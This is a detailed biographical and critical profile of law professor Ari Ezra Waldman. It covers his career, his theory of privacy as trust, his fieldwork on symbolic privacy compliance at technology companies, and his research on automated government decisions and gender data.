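# Ari Ezra Waldman: career and research on privacy, technology and power

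## Education, legal practice and academic career

Ari Ezra Waldman is an American law professor and sociologist who studies how technology companies and governments collect and use information about people, and how far the law restrains them. He is professor of law and, by courtesy, of sociology at the University of California, Irvine, where he directs the law school's Center for Technology & Justice. Much of his research concerns LGBTQ people, for whom exposure can be unusually harmful. In his CV, Waldman says he is interested in how technology "can be weaponized against marginalized populations".

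Waldman came to AI through his work on privacy. Software that scores or sorts people relies on personal data, so questions he had been asking about Facebook (who designs the product, what the company has to disclose, whether any regulator can make it stop) arose again when firms and government agencies began to use algorithms to make decisions. Four years before ChatGPT's release, Waldman (2018), in *Written Statement of Ari Ezra Waldman*, asked a House subcommittee to regulate the AI tools Facebook planned to use to police its platform. His faculty page, UC Irvine Law's *Ari Waldman*, lists two articles on AI and prediction for 2027.

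Information privacy law governs who may collect, use and share information about people. When Waldman testified in 2018, the United States had no comprehensive privacy statute, only laws for particular contexts. Much of what those laws did not cover was left to notice and consent, under which a company may use personal data once it has disclosed the use and the person has agreed. In practice, the disclosure is a privacy policy that hardly anyone reads. Automated decision-making is the use of software, including AI, to make or shape decisions about people. Waldman's *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State* (2023) describes how government agencies feed sex and gender data into systems that distribute benefits, verify identity and secure spaces.

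### Education and early practice

Waldman earned a history degree from Harvard College in 2002 and a law degree from Harvard Law School in 2005. He later studied sociology at Columbia, where he received a master's degree in 2013 and a doctorate in May 2015. By then he was already on the faculty of New York Law School. His dissertation, "Privacy as Trust: Information Flow in a Networked World", became his first book, *Privacy as Trust*, in 2018.

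Law professors mostly work from statutes, regulations and court opinions, and argue about what these mean or should mean. Such materials can show that a statute requires a company to build privacy into its products, but they are much less useful for finding out whether any of its engineers have heard of the requirement. To learn that, a sociologist interviews people, runs a survey, or collects a few thousand forms and counts what is on them. Waldman's paper *Designing Without Privacy* is an early example of this approach. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger had already documented how organizations handle privacy from the inside, and in an interview with the IAPP, the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Waldman said he was "hypothesizing that there needs to be a buy-in from the engineers" who build the products. He could not have tested that hypothesis by reading case law.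 However, the method's findings depend on who was willing to talk, and a law professor still needs a separate argument to get from what people do to what the law should require.

From 2005 to 2007, Waldman was a litigation and intellectual property associate at Fried, Frank, Harris, Shriver & Jacobson. He taught legal writing at American University's law school in Washington in 2007 and 2008, then returned to practice at Winston & Strawn, where he was a senior associate working on appeals and critical motions until 2010. He also clerked for Judge Scott W. Stucky of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which hears appeals from courts-martial. Neither his CV nor *Ari Ezra Waldman*, his profile in Justia's online legal directory, gives a date for the clerkship, but both place it between his jobs at the two firms. The clerkship probably influenced his 2011 piece "Military Justice is Alive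 and Well".

Waldman next taught at California Western School of Law in San Diego. An author biography published at the time by Towleroad, a gay news site, lists his fields as criminal law, criminal procedure, LGBT law, and law and economics, but not privacy. He told Congress in 2018 that he had been studying technology in daily life for eight years, or since about 2010, so he seems to have taken up the subject after he began teaching.

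He wrote weekly for Towleroad on law and LGBT issues, became its legal editor, and kept contributing after moving back to New York. His scholarly articles from those years covered similar subjects. He wrote about anti-gay bullying in schools in 2012, and in 2013 about marriage rights and student speech that targets someone's identity. Bullying connects this early writing to his later work on privacy, because by then much of it had moved online, where bullies often used private information against their victims.

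### New York Law School and the harassment clinic

Waldman started at New York Law School as an adjunct in September 2012 and became associate director of its Institute for Information Law and Policy in June 2013. He joined the full-time faculty as an associate professor in 2014, received tenure in 2018 and held a named chair in 2020, the year he left. He directed the school's Innovation Center for Law and Technology from 2014 to 2020.

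He also founded the school's Data Privacy Project. According to WGBH's *Ari Ezra Waldman*, students and faculty from several disciplines worked there on notice and choice, privacy and design, and trust and disclosure. Between 2016 and 2018 he published on much the same topics: a study of trust and sharing on Facebook, a statistical analysis of how companies design their privacy policies, and an article on notice and design.

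The best-known project was the Tyler Clementi Institute for Internet Safety, a service for victims of cyber-harassment. Clementi was an 18-year-old Rutgers University student who killed himself in 2010 after his roommate secretly used a webcam to record him with another man. His parents co-founded a foundation in his name, and Waldman joined its board in 2013. The law school and the foundation opened the institute in 2015, with Waldman as founder. In PinkNews' *Institute to combat cyber-harassment launches in memory of gay teen Tyler Clementi* (2015), he complained that "still our legal system fails to take cyberabuse seriously" and said the institute would produce a steady supply of lawyers who could represent victims. The school also held a conference, where he called for digital safety lessons starting in the upper years of elementary school, according to CBS News' *Tyler Clementi Internet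 Safety Conference Tackles Cyber Harassment*.

The institute's main practical work was a free legal clinic. Law students, supervised by a faculty member and an experienced practitioner, represented victims of online harassment, cyberbullying and nonconsensual pornography (intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown). Waldman (2016) explained why he thought this necessary in *Stories of Cyberharassment Expose the Dark Side of the Internet*. Victims can in principle go to the police or sue, but many officers do not know which laws apply, most lawyers have no training in the field, and most victims cannot afford a lawyer. Those who reach court often face judges and jurors who think of online abuse as just words.

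A free clinic that trains lawyers directly addresses the shortage of trained lawyers and the cost. It can do less about two other obstacles mentioned in the same column. Once an image has spread to hundreds of websites, nobody can reliably remove every copy. A lawsuit can also attract more abuse. Zoe Quinn, one of the first targets of the Gamergate harassment campaign against women in video gaming, faced further attacks because of her case against her attacker.

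WGBH called the clinic the first of its kind at a law school, and the only one at that point. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cyberharassment Clinic at New York Law School* (2023) still listed it as active three years after Waldman, its founder, left the school. These accounts, like Waldman's own, describe what the clinic offers but give no client numbers or case outcomes, so it is hard to judge how much the clinic achieved.

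### Princeton, Northeastern and Irvine

Waldman was Microsoft Visiting Professor of Information Technology at Princeton University's School of Public and International Affairs in 2019 and 2020, and taught a seminar there on digital civil rights. In 2020 he moved to Northeastern University in Boston. He held a joint appointment in law and computer science, although his degrees are in history, law and sociology.

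At Northeastern he directed the law school's Center for Law, Information, and Creativity. Public biographies don't describe the center's work, but his grants indicate what he was researching in those years. The university gave him two awards of $50,000 each to study surveillance and discrimination on social platforms. The Knight Foundation gave $25,000 for research on misinformation, and the Anti-Monopoly Fund of the Economic Security Project gave $45,000 in two grants, for work on misinformation in the law and on new ways of governing privacy. Waldman went on to argue, in a 2023 article on constitutional litigation, that courts help to launder misinformation when they rework the tests by which they judge laws on abortion or LGBTQ rights. His book *Industry Unbound* (2021) examines how technology companies handle privacy law internally. In 2022 and 2023 he held a humanities fellowship to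 study how the law treats expertise, a subject he returned to in *Challenging Technology Expertise* (2026).

In 2020, Waldman founded Legally Queer, a social media account that posts short summaries of landmark LGBTQ cases and laws on their anniversaries. UC Irvine Law describes it as public education about the courts' role in achieving equality. In his CV, Waldman calls it an "educational, activist, and advocacy project" and lists the importance of a progressive judiciary among its themes.

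Waldman joined UC Irvine in 2023, and the law school launched the Center for Technology & Justice under his direction on November 5, 2025. According to UC Irvine Law's *About the Center*, its mission is to study how information technology affects law and society and how they affect the technology. The center's subject areas include AI and algorithmic decision-making, privacy, social media, financial technology and tort law.

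Daily Journal's *UC Irvine Law launches Center for Technology & Justice* (2025) reported that the Futures Project is to bring together scholars, policymakers and civil society groups to develop frameworks for governing privacy and AI. The Information Theory Project is to develop legal doctrines for new technologies, and the Youth Privacy Project is to draft state laws that protect minors from exploitative uses of their data. Students can spend a year working one-to-one with a professor on a topic such as privacy, finance or copyright, and must produce something usable, such as a memo, a report or testimony.

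According to UC Irvine Law's *Our Programs*, the center also plans to fund outside research on image- and video-based sexual abuse in queer communities, including deepfake pornography and sextortion. It will name one to four social scientists a year as Cyber Civil Rights Fellows, with stipends of $3,000 to $5,000. The partner is the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an advocacy group against this kind of abuse. Waldman has sat on the group's board since 2019, so the program links two organizations he helps run. The New York clinic took on cases involving the same kind of abuse ten years earlier.

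It is too early to expect many results. UC Irvine Law's *Events* lists three events between January and April 2026: a session on data privacy, a talk by the law professor Ryan Calo on a book about method in law and technology, and a conversation with Ngozi Okidegbe about whose expertise counts. The youth privacy work has the longest head start, since Waldman and the law professor Danielle Keats Citron had already published *Rethinking Youth Privacy* in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2025 and have a second article, on the constitutional questions, forthcoming.

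### Honors, boards and political work

Waldman's CV lists many awards, which vary widely in significance. He marks some as internal to New York Law School. The awards from other scholars in the field are the best evidence of his standing.

| Honor | Given by | Year | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best paper | Privacy Law Scholars Conference | 2017 | *Designing Without Privacy* |
| Best paper | Privacy Law Scholars Conference | 2019 | *Privacy Law's False Promise* |
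| Elected member | American Law Institute | 2019 | – |
| Article Prize (shared) | Law and Society Association | 2024 | *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State* |
| Dukeminier Award | Williams Institute, UCLA | 2024 | *Disorderly Content* |
| Dukeminier Award | Williams Institute, UCLA | 2025 | *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State* |

The Privacy Law Scholars Conference (PLSC) is the field's main annual meeting, where academics bring unpublished drafts for criticism. Attendees voted for the 2017 winner. Waldman says that nobody else has won twice with papers written alone, and the list of winners in PLSC's *Honors & Awards* supports this. Danielle Citron and Woodrow Hartzog also appear twice under the same award, but each shared at least one win with a co-author. The IAPP, the professional association of people who run privacy programs, paid for the award until 2019.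 Many of these people work inside the companies that Waldman criticizes in his winning papers. PLSC has since cut its ties with the association to protect its independence.

Waldman and Bernadette Atuahene were joint winners of the Law and Society Association prize, announced in May 2024 (Law and Society Association, 2024). UC Irvine Law's faculty page dates the prize to 2023 in one place and 2024 in another; 2024 is correct, and the article came out in 2023. The association praised the article for working "as both an empirical article and a legal argument", a direct endorsement of the sociological approach.

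The Williams Institute, a research center at the UCLA School of Law, gives the Dukeminier Awards each year to a handful of articles on sexual orientation and gender identity law. Waldman won a first award for an article on how platforms moderate sexual content (Williams Institute, 2024) and a second for the gender data article (Williams Institute, 2025). A single article therefore accounts for two of the six honors in the table. According to UC Irvine Law, only ten scholars have won a Dukeminier twice.

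Waldman is a member of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and advises its project on defamation and privacy. Courts often follow the institute's summaries of American law. Its principles on data privacy cite *Privacy as Trust* and *Designing Without Privacy*. This is some evidence that his ideas have had influence outside law reviews, though being cited does not mean they have been adopted as rules.

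He has chaired PLSC since 2020. The American Law Institute's member profile, *Ari Ezra Waldman*, credits him with using his first three-year term to open up access to the conference, standardize its policies and build a law and technology community committed to anti-racism. He also chairs the board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that litigates and lobbies for privacy rights. EPIC (2021) announced that he would join the board in January 2022, after several years on its advisory board. A year later, EPIC (2023) named him chair-elect while Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, was chair. According to his CV, he was due to take over in 2024.

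Waldman's political work has all been with Democrats. He has advised Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden, Kirsten Gillibrand and Brian Schatz on privacy legislation, and Representatives Katherine Clark on cyberharassment and Beto O'Rourke on the liability of online platforms. He led the privacy and technology policy team of Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign from April 2019 to January 2020, and chaired an LGBTQ policy group for Joe Biden's campaign in the summer and autumn of 2020. Readers should know that Waldman, who finds privacy law too weak in his research, also chairs a group that campaigns to strengthen it, though this doesn't count against the research, which has to be judged on its data and methods. He is open about the connection between his scholarship and his advocacy. Testifying to a California Assembly committee in March 2026, he introduced himself as someone who works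 where information technology, privacy and queer civil rights meet (Waldman, 2026).

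## Surveys of users and fieldwork inside technology companies

### From online harassment to a theory of trust

Waldman's theory of privacy grew out of his work on harassment. After the early articles on bullying, he wrote about how online abuse and discrimination reinforce each other, about using copyright law against people who post intimate images, and about student speech online. In the preface to *Privacy as Trust* (2018), he says the book began as a proposal on the cyberharassment of LGBTQ people and became a dissertation on privacy in general.

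If a gay teenager comes out to a friend and the friend tells the whole school, the teenager is harmed, but American privacy law gives him little protection because he shared the secret himself. The law has often treated information as no longer private once its owner has told anyone, an approach the law professor Daniel Solove calls the "secrecy paradigm". This raises the question of what the law owes people who share information with others.

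Waldman first answered this in *Privacy as Trust* (2015), an article with the same main title as the book. He argues that whether people share information depends on whether they trust the recipient, and that a privacy violation feels like a betrayal because it is one. Trust here means expecting the other person to respect certain norms of confidentiality and discretion. To decide whether a relationship was one of trust, a court would weigh the parties' experience with each other, how far their social networks overlap, whether they share an identity, and other circumstances. In his view, if the relationship was one of trust, the law should protect the information against misuse or wider disclosure, even though it is no longer secret.

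Waldman also rejects individual choice as the test of privacy. Notice and consent relies on people making informed, rational decisions about their data, and there is good evidence that they don't. He cites experiments by Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein, who found that people disclose more when they believe others are disclosing too, and an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits would take 244 hours a year. People also often have no real choice about sharing their data.

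Privacy as trust implies that companies have something like the duties of a fiduciary, a person such as a lawyer or trustee who must act in someone else's interest. A company that collects data for one purpose could not then use it against the customer, whatever the privacy policy said. Other scholars, including Solove and Jack Balkin, had also proposed fiduciary duties for data companies. Waldman contributed a sociological account of why such duties make sense.

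I see two difficulties with the theory. A test that weighs all the circumstances is hard to apply in advance, so neither a company nor a confidant can be sure what it permits. Also, if sharing is often unavoidable, then it isn't always a sign of trust. People give their medical history to insurers they distrust. To protect them, the law has to impose the duty because the insurer *ought* to be trustworthy, which is a different argument from saying the customer trusted it.

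### An intimate image passed on

In *A Breach of Trust* (2017), Waldman examines the civil claims a woman could bring if she sent her boyfriend an intimate photograph and he posted it online after they separated. A claim for public disclosure of private facts may fail because she had already shown the picture to somebody. Copyright law helps only if she took the photograph herself. Suing the website is usually hopeless because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields most sites from liability for what their users post. By Waldman's count, 35 states and the District of Columbia had made nonconsensual pornography a crime by 2016, but only nine states offered victims a civil remedy.

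He recommends that lawyers add an older claim, breach of confidentiality. The woman would have to show that she disclosed the image when her boyfriend knew, or should have known, that she expected him to keep it to himself. She would also have to show that he passed it on without her consent and that this harmed her. Sending him the picture could defeat her privacy claim, but it is part of what she must prove for breach of confidentiality. His motive doesn't matter, and neither does who took the photograph.

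This claim fits the ex-boyfriend's case well but is less useful elsewhere. A stranger who finds the picture and reposts it never received it in confidence from her. The claim also does not suit secret recordings like the one made of Tyler Clementi, where the victim disclosed nothing to the person recording. Waldman concedes that tort law cannot solve the problem alone and that the American version of this claim is underdeveloped. Judges would have to borrow from Britain, where the law of confidence is much stronger.

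The article also makes the broader claim that these betrayals damage the trust on which all social relationships depend. Waldman had spoken to nearly 60 LGBTQ targets of online harassment, and those whose images had been shared described severe distress. One man, Steven, who found nude pictures of himself on several pornography sites, felt sick every day and barely slept. These interviews are strong evidence of what the abuse does to its victims, but they can't show that other people trust each other less as a result.

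### What users say about sharing

In *Privacy, Sharing, and Trust*, a study of Facebook users, Waldman (2016) reports that trust was a significant factor in people's willingness to share personal information on social networks. He argues that Facebook designs its interface around this link. Seeing what friends have done nudges users to do the same, which can help them judge when it is safe to interact. But Facebook also uses the trust between friends to get people to share information with advertisers. Users may not notice the difference, and Waldman wants consumer protection regulators to intervene.

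The survey supports the first part of this argument better than the second. People who say they trust a platform may also say they are willing to share on it, but their trust may have come from years of sharing there without trouble. People may also share more or less than they say they would. A survey of users can't establish what Facebook's designers intended.

When Waldman wrote *A Breach of Trust*, he pointed out that there were no figures on how often LGBTQ people became victims of nonconsensual pornography, and he was already collecting some. For the second study, *Law, Privacy, and Online Dating* (2019), he surveyed gay and bisexual men who used dating apps, interviewed users, and analyzed the platforms' content moderation policies. He found that men on apps that match people by location were victims more often than either the general population or lesbian, gay and bisexual people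 as a whole.

The interviews help explain why. The apps create such strong norms of disclosure that users almost have to share personal information, and users have developed their own techniques for building trust and staying safe. This is a problem for notice and consent, because a man who has to send pictures to get a reply has consented only in a limited sense. Waldman partly blames the law for giving platforms too little incentive to design for safety.

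I trust the study more on how users experience the apps than on the exact size of the gap in rates. Waldman warned in 2017 that figures on this abuse are hard to get because of self-reporting biases and probable underreporting. Victims may be more eager than others to answer a survey on the subject, or too ashamed to answer. Men who use these apps probably also send more intimate pictures than most people, which would raise their risk even on a well-designed app.

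### Interviews with engineers and lawyers

Waldman's research on companies started from Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They had interviewed chief privacy officers and come away impressed. The officers saw themselves as stewards of customers' data and treated the law as a minimum. They also described placing privacy staff in business units so that products would be designed with privacy in mind from the start. But privacy officers don't write code, so the interviews left open whether any of this reached the engineers.

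For the research behind *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed nearly 80 technologists over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, as well as 14 lawyers at private firms. The article draws on 40 of the interviews. His subjects had worked at companies ranging from start-ups to Google and Facebook. About a third came through snowball sampling, in which interviewees suggest others. He also approached people at technology conferences and recruited several through the mailing list of Out in Tech, a nonprofit for LGBTQ people in the industry. All but one wanted some degree of anonymity.

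Many of the technologists had no clear idea what privacy meant. Those who did mostly thought it meant telling users what happens to their data, or keeping hackers out. Nine explicitly equated it with encryption. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case in a five-minute talk. Fifteen said it was hard to take users' needs into account in practice. Four interviewees objected that there is no single user to design for, and one solution was to design for "the only person I know: myself".

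The lawyers were not much help. Many could spot subtle privacy problems in a new technology, but they waited for engineers to bring the problems to them. Those engineers had no privacy training, and some had never met a lawyer or privacy specialist at work. One lawyer admitted to writing privacy policies with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US privacy regulator, as the intended reader, because nobody else reads them.

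On paper, Google had what Bamberger and Mulligan recommended. It set up a privacy team in 2010 after several failures. But former employees told Waldman that the team cared mainly about whether a product could be hacked, and that it reviewed designs at the end of the process, much like the legal and marketing departments. Some thought the team did not want to hinder the engineers.

Waldman says his sample does not represent all technologists or lawyers, and it included no African American technologists. He also reports that companies that had faced strong action from regulators were better at building privacy into design, though Google was an exception.

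### How a strong law becomes symbolic compliance

The interviews were the first part of a larger project, which became *Industry Unbound* (2021). Waldman spent nearly four years on the fieldwork. Paul Ohm's *Why Bad Privacy Happens to Good People* (2022) reports 125 interviews, and Cofone and Lalande's *Plus ça change* reports that ninety technologists were interviewed or observed, only seventeen of them women. Because the book continues the earlier work, the two probably draw on some of the same people and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

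The book adds observation from inside three companies, which Waldman does not name. According to ZDNET's *Industry Unbound, book review*, he embedded himself in them. He attended meetings and watched teams design products. He also read confidential documents, according to *In Industry Unbound, Waldman Exposes how Big Tech Systematically Undermines Our Privacy* (Northeastern University School of Law, 2021). He probably had to keep the companies anonymous to get this access. But because they are unnamed, outsiders can't check his account against the companies' own or judge how typical the three firms are.

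Waldman set out to explain why technology companies' products collected as much data as ever even though privacy law seemed to be getting much stronger. The European Union had its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), California had passed its own privacy act, and companies had hired thousands of privacy staff. In the introduction to *Industry Unbound*, he blames a process with three parts, which he calls discourse, compliance and design.

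Waldman found that executives and senior lawyers at technology companies define privacy as giving users control over their data, which demands little of the companies. Many employees privately hold broader views, but these rarely reach legal briefs, products or testimony to Congress. Waldman spent more than a week with one privacy team at a medium-sized company and read the many reports and policies it had produced. He told Solove in *Ari Waldman Interview* that almost all of them concerned consent and transparency. Even a "comprehensive" review of the company's products covered only their privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. When he asked the staff why their work was so much narrower than their own ideas of privacy, they defended it as a way of building trust.

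This narrow definition shapes compliance. The GDPR requires some companies to assess the privacy risks of what they build. At two companies, Waldman found that staff had reduced the assessment to a small chart on engineers' desks, and at one of them the engineers had instructions to tick "no" in every box. Privacy staff also described the assessments as a way to find risks to the company, such as lawsuits, although they were meant to find risks to consumers. Large companies buy much of their compliance from vendors, whose forms arrive more than half completed. Waldman uses the term "symbolic compliance" for policies, forms and offices that show obedience to a law without achieving its purpose.

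Waldman had published the legal half of this argument a year earlier in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), which adopts the theory of legal endogeneity that the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed from workplace discrimination law. Under this theory, vague laws leave companies to work out what compliance means. Their compliance staff interpret the law in terms of efficiency and legal risk, and set up trainings, audits and paper trails accordingly. Once these become common, judges and regulators start to accept them as proof that a company has obeyed the law, so companies have in effect rewritten the law that was supposed to restrain them.

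Waldman's interviews with engineers, privacy staff and vendors are good evidence for the middle of this sequence. The last step, in which courts and regulators defer to the paperwork, happens outside the company, so fieldwork in an office can't establish it. That deference also takes time to develop, and Waldman described the European and Californian laws as still new when the article came out.

In product design, engineers work on small, separate tasks, so privacy easily becomes someone else's job. They also want goals they can code for, unlike "respect what users expect." Teams leave out privacy staff because those staff seem to lack technical skills or might slow the work down. Women were absent from most of the design meetings. In those they attended, Waldman counted seven times when men ignored a woman's idea and then repeated it, and thirteen when someone told a woman her design idea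 had no merit. He thinks this matters for the products as well as the women, because people who face more stalking and harassment are quicker to see how a feature could enable them.

Waldman found many employees who sincerely cared about privacy, and his explanation does not depend on bad faith. He argues that repeating these routines every day teaches employees to mistake the paperwork for actual privacy protection. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022) extends the argument to privacy law as a whole. It argues that a combination of individual rights and internal procedures has come to look like the normal form of privacy law, so legislators keep enacting more of it.

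### Remedies and objections

If companies can reduce any procedure to filling out a form, requiring more procedures won't help much. Waldman therefore wants outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition, and independent audits modeled on securities law. He would also break up the largest companies, impose criminal penalties for privacy invasions and for misrepresentations by managers, and give privacy workers stronger job protection. He also suggests that these workers form a union. The last two proposals follow quite directly from the fieldwork, because employees who can't easily be fired can more easily object to a product. Breaking up the companies needs a separate argument, since start-ups in his study paid little attention to privacy either.

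Bamberger and Mulligan's findings and Waldman's can both be true of the same company, because Bamberger and Mulligan asked leading privacy officers what they were trying to do, while Waldman asked engineers what had reached them. In 2018 Waldman wrote that the officers' vision was not yet "fully realized" and recommended changes in company structure to help it spread. By 2021 he was more pessimistic. Ohm calls the book a "respectful corrective" to Bamberger and Mulligan's more optimistic conclusions.

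Solove disagrees with Waldman more directly. He thinks many privacy laws and internal privacy programs are generally good, despite significant shortcomings, and he asked Waldman whether such programs are hollow by nature or just badly run. Waldman answered that "the very approach is flawed", because the programs sit inside companies that profit from data. He saw no way for an internal program to provide real accountability, and said regulators should have access to internal documents and judge companies by whether their products protect privacy.

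I think this goes further than his evidence. Fieldwork can show that a privacy program is weak, but not what the products would have been like without it. That would require comparing similar companies with and without such programs, or the same products before and after a program was introduced. Waldman names exceptions, including the Signal messaging app and the Firefox browser, and it would be useful to know what their makers do differently. His answer is also hard to reconcile with the book's final chapter, which, according to Cofone and Lalande, recommends integrating privacy professionals better into design teams, since that would be pointless if internal programs could never work.

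The claim that companies have taught their staff a "false consciousness", as Waldman put it to Solove, has a similar problem. When the privacy team defended its work, he took this as a sign of cognitive dissonance or willful blindness. He may have been right, but some of them may simply have believed that readable privacy policies do some good, and it is hard to see what they could have said to change his mind.

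Cofone and Lalande find the book persuasive but complain that it never defines the limits of the "information industry". Because nearly every large business now collects data, they suggest that Waldman's conclusions may apply to the whole economy. That seems plausible for compliance paperwork, which Edelman had already found in ordinary workplaces. It is less certain for the findings on product design, which come from technology companies.

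Douglas (2022) reviewed *Industry Unbound* for the *Law & Society Review*, and Waldman's CV lists the review as favorable. The book's reception has generally been warm, but it comes largely from a small field whose members know each other's work well. Waldman thanks Cofone, Ohm, Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan in *Designing Without Privacy*. The privacy officers and engineers he describes would also make useful reviewers, especially any who think their work has changed a product.

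## Experiments and public records on automated decisions

### Due process for software

When a company or government agency lets software decide who gets a loan or a benefit, the people it turns down often can't find out why. In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, Waldman (2019) argues that systems based on big data and machine learning are as prone to error, bias and arbitrariness as human decision-makers, but seem impossible to question. They therefore undermine due process, which roughly means that people should learn of a decision against them and get a fair chance to contest it.

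Lawyers had been working on remedies for a decade. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, proposed quality controls and audit trails that would let officials reconstruct how a system reached its decision. Others wanted agencies to assess a system's impact before adopting it, or to keep a "human in the loop" who could overrule it. Waldman thinks such procedures are not enough. In a footnote to *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State*, he objects that they are easy to capture because compliance staff carry them out and management values shape them.

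Waldman had already made this argument about privacy law, and an impact assessment for an algorithm could easily become the same box-ticking he saw at technology companies. The comparison works less well for appeals, because a company fills out an assessment on its own, while an appeal involves someone who has lost money or a job and wants the decision changed. Companies can make appeals useless too, but they have to deal with the person complaining while they do it.

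### What makes a decision seem legitimate

In 2022, Waldman and the business ethics scholar Kirsten Martin published two peer-reviewed experiments on the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic decisions, meaning how far people regard a decision as acceptable and properly made. Both are factorial vignette surveys, in which respondents rate short scenarios whose details vary at random. For example, one scenario might describe a company whose algorithm rejects a job applicant and allows no appeal, while another describes the same rejection with an appeal. Because the details vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one changes the ratings. Asking people directly which safeguards they value would be less reliable, since many have never thought about it.

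*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, covers decisions by companies. Martin and Waldman varied each decision's importance, outcome, data and safeguards. Good outcomes made decisions seem more legitimate, and an appeal process made up for some of the damage from a bad outcome, but notices and impact assessments generally did not help. Most of the gains from good outcomes and appeals disappeared when the algorithm relied on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or a person's race.

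The other experiment, *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, published in *Big Data & Society*, compares algorithms with human decision-makers in public policy. Keeping a human in the loop raised perceived legitimacy, most of all for high-stakes decisions in areas such as parole, policing and healthcare. Respondents also penalized human decision-makers more heavily than algorithms for the same mistakes.

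Random variation makes these experiments the strongest causal designs in Waldman's research, but they explain only people's opinions. Human oversight raised the ratings even for systems likely to make significant errors, so people may accept a bad system because someone is nominally watching it. Respondents also read in a vignette that an appeal is available, but don't learn whether anyone ever wins one. A company that offered hopeless appeals might therefore get the same benefit, which would be a case of symbolic compliance.

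A regulator who kept only the safeguards that raised the legitimacy ratings might drop one that the others need. Notices did little for those ratings, but a person who is never told that an algorithm made a decision can't appeal it. The respondents also had nothing at stake, and someone who has just lost disability benefits may care a great deal about an explanation that a survey respondent skims.

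### From a box on a form to a fraud flag

Waldman's next project started with people affected by automated decisions. Toby P., a pseudonym, is a transgender man in Colorado who suffered a disabling injury at work. His employer reported the injury on the state's standard form and ticked "Female", which matched his personnel file and the sex recorded at his birth. Toby said state databases listed him as male everywhere else. Colorado's fraud-detection software compares the form with those databases, and it denied his claim. After seven months, 25 phone calls, 16 refiled forms and two demand letters, Toby still had no compensation and told Waldman he was "basically bankrupt".

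This kind of software does data matching, which means it compares two sets of records to decide whether they describe the same person. It treats a mismatch as a sign of fraud. Transgender people are especially likely to be flagged because their documents often don't match. States have different rules for changing the sex on a birth certificate or a driver's license, and some people can't afford to meet the medical requirements. Giving whatever answer matches the old documents doesn't solve the problem, because lying on a government form is a crime and another form could still trigger the same flag.

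Data matching also goes wrong for other reasons. In 2013, Michigan introduced an automated fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance that flagged nearly 50,000 applicants, few of whom had committed fraud. The state garnished wages and took money from bank accounts. Waldman attributes those errors to incorrect or outdated records in general, so part of what happened to Toby may come from careless matching, which better testing would reduce for everyone.

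Toby's story comes from a telephone interview, and the reason for the denial is his own understanding of what the software did. Colorado's record of the decision would be better evidence. If he is right, the problem was using sex to check his identity at all. A third option on the form would not have helped him, because he is a man and "Male" was already an option.

The article's other opening case is an airport body scanner that flagged Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, because their body matched neither its male nor its female pattern. This is clearly exclusion, but it fits Waldman's account of forms and databases less well, because the machine scanned a body without needing anyone's records.

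### Whether law produces the result

In *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State*, Waldman argues that law did much to build the automated state. Other scholars mostly see law as absent or as the solution. Sonia Katyal and Jessica Jung argue that privacy law has given people too little protection, and Shoshana Zuboff writes of technology companies operating amid "lawlessness". Many others propose ways to hold algorithms accountable after they do harm.

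Statutes in 37 states require applicants for a driver's license or identity card to give their sex, and eight more states ask for gender. Similar rules cover firearm licenses and jobs such as chiropractor and commercial fisher. The statutes rarely specify how to ask, so civil servants choose the answer options. Laws in 17 states require or request the sex or gender of people registering to vote, and 14 of those states offered only male and female on the form.

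Other laws and agreements spread the answers beyond the agency that collected them. Florida's motor vehicle department had at least 1,172 active data-sharing agreements, and Washington's licensing department shared driver data, including gender, with at least 349 other agencies. Shared databases also make states conform to their categories. The national database of drivers with suspended or revoked licenses accepts only male or female, so a state that records anything else cannot pass that entry on. More than half of the relevant agreements Waldman obtained treated sex and gender as the same thing.

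Statutes require agencies to use software for tasks such as enforcing child support or screening applicants for public health insurance, and to save money in the process. A system built for efficiency is designed to be right about most people most of the time, so it can still be wrong about a group that makes up less than 1% of the population. Programmers often store gender as a variable with two possible values because it saves memory and prevents stray entries.

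Agencies could catch the problem when they buy the software, but they tend to treat the purchase as a technical matter, and their contracts protect the vendor's trade secrets. At least 21 states have a trade secrecy privilege in their rules of evidence, which makes the software harder to examine in court. Privacy assessments don't help much either. West Virginia's form includes gender in its list of personal information but has no space to explain how a system uses it. Its questions about safeguards accept only "yes", "no" or "NA".

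Statutes and signed agreements provide very good evidence that law gathers and spreads the data. The evidence that law makes the data binary is weaker. By Waldman's own account, most statutes leave the answer options open, and officials choose male and female out of habit or because it seems like common sense. He counts these choices as "law on the ground", but if law includes almost anything an agency does, the claim that law produced the outcome becomes hard to disprove. Katyal and Jung could accept all his facts and still argue that a strong privacy statute would have prevented the harm.

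Waldman's claim that nearly 200 state laws link automation, efficiency and the work of chief information officers is less certain than it looks. The number comes from a keyword search with 203 hits, and the search terms covered chief officers, efficiency and cost, but not automation.

A better test would compare how often transgender and nonbinary claimants are falsely flagged for fraud in states that require a nonbinary option on the driver's license application, as California does, and in the many states that don't. If law matters as much as Waldman thinks, those rates should change when the law does.

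### Why the forms differ

For the same project, Waldman scraped more than 50,000 public documents from the websites of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and coded the gender questions on more than 7,000 forms. The *Columbia Law Review* article gives a figure of more than 12,000 forms, apparently from the same scraping effort. The gender questions were inconsistent at every level, including within a single form.

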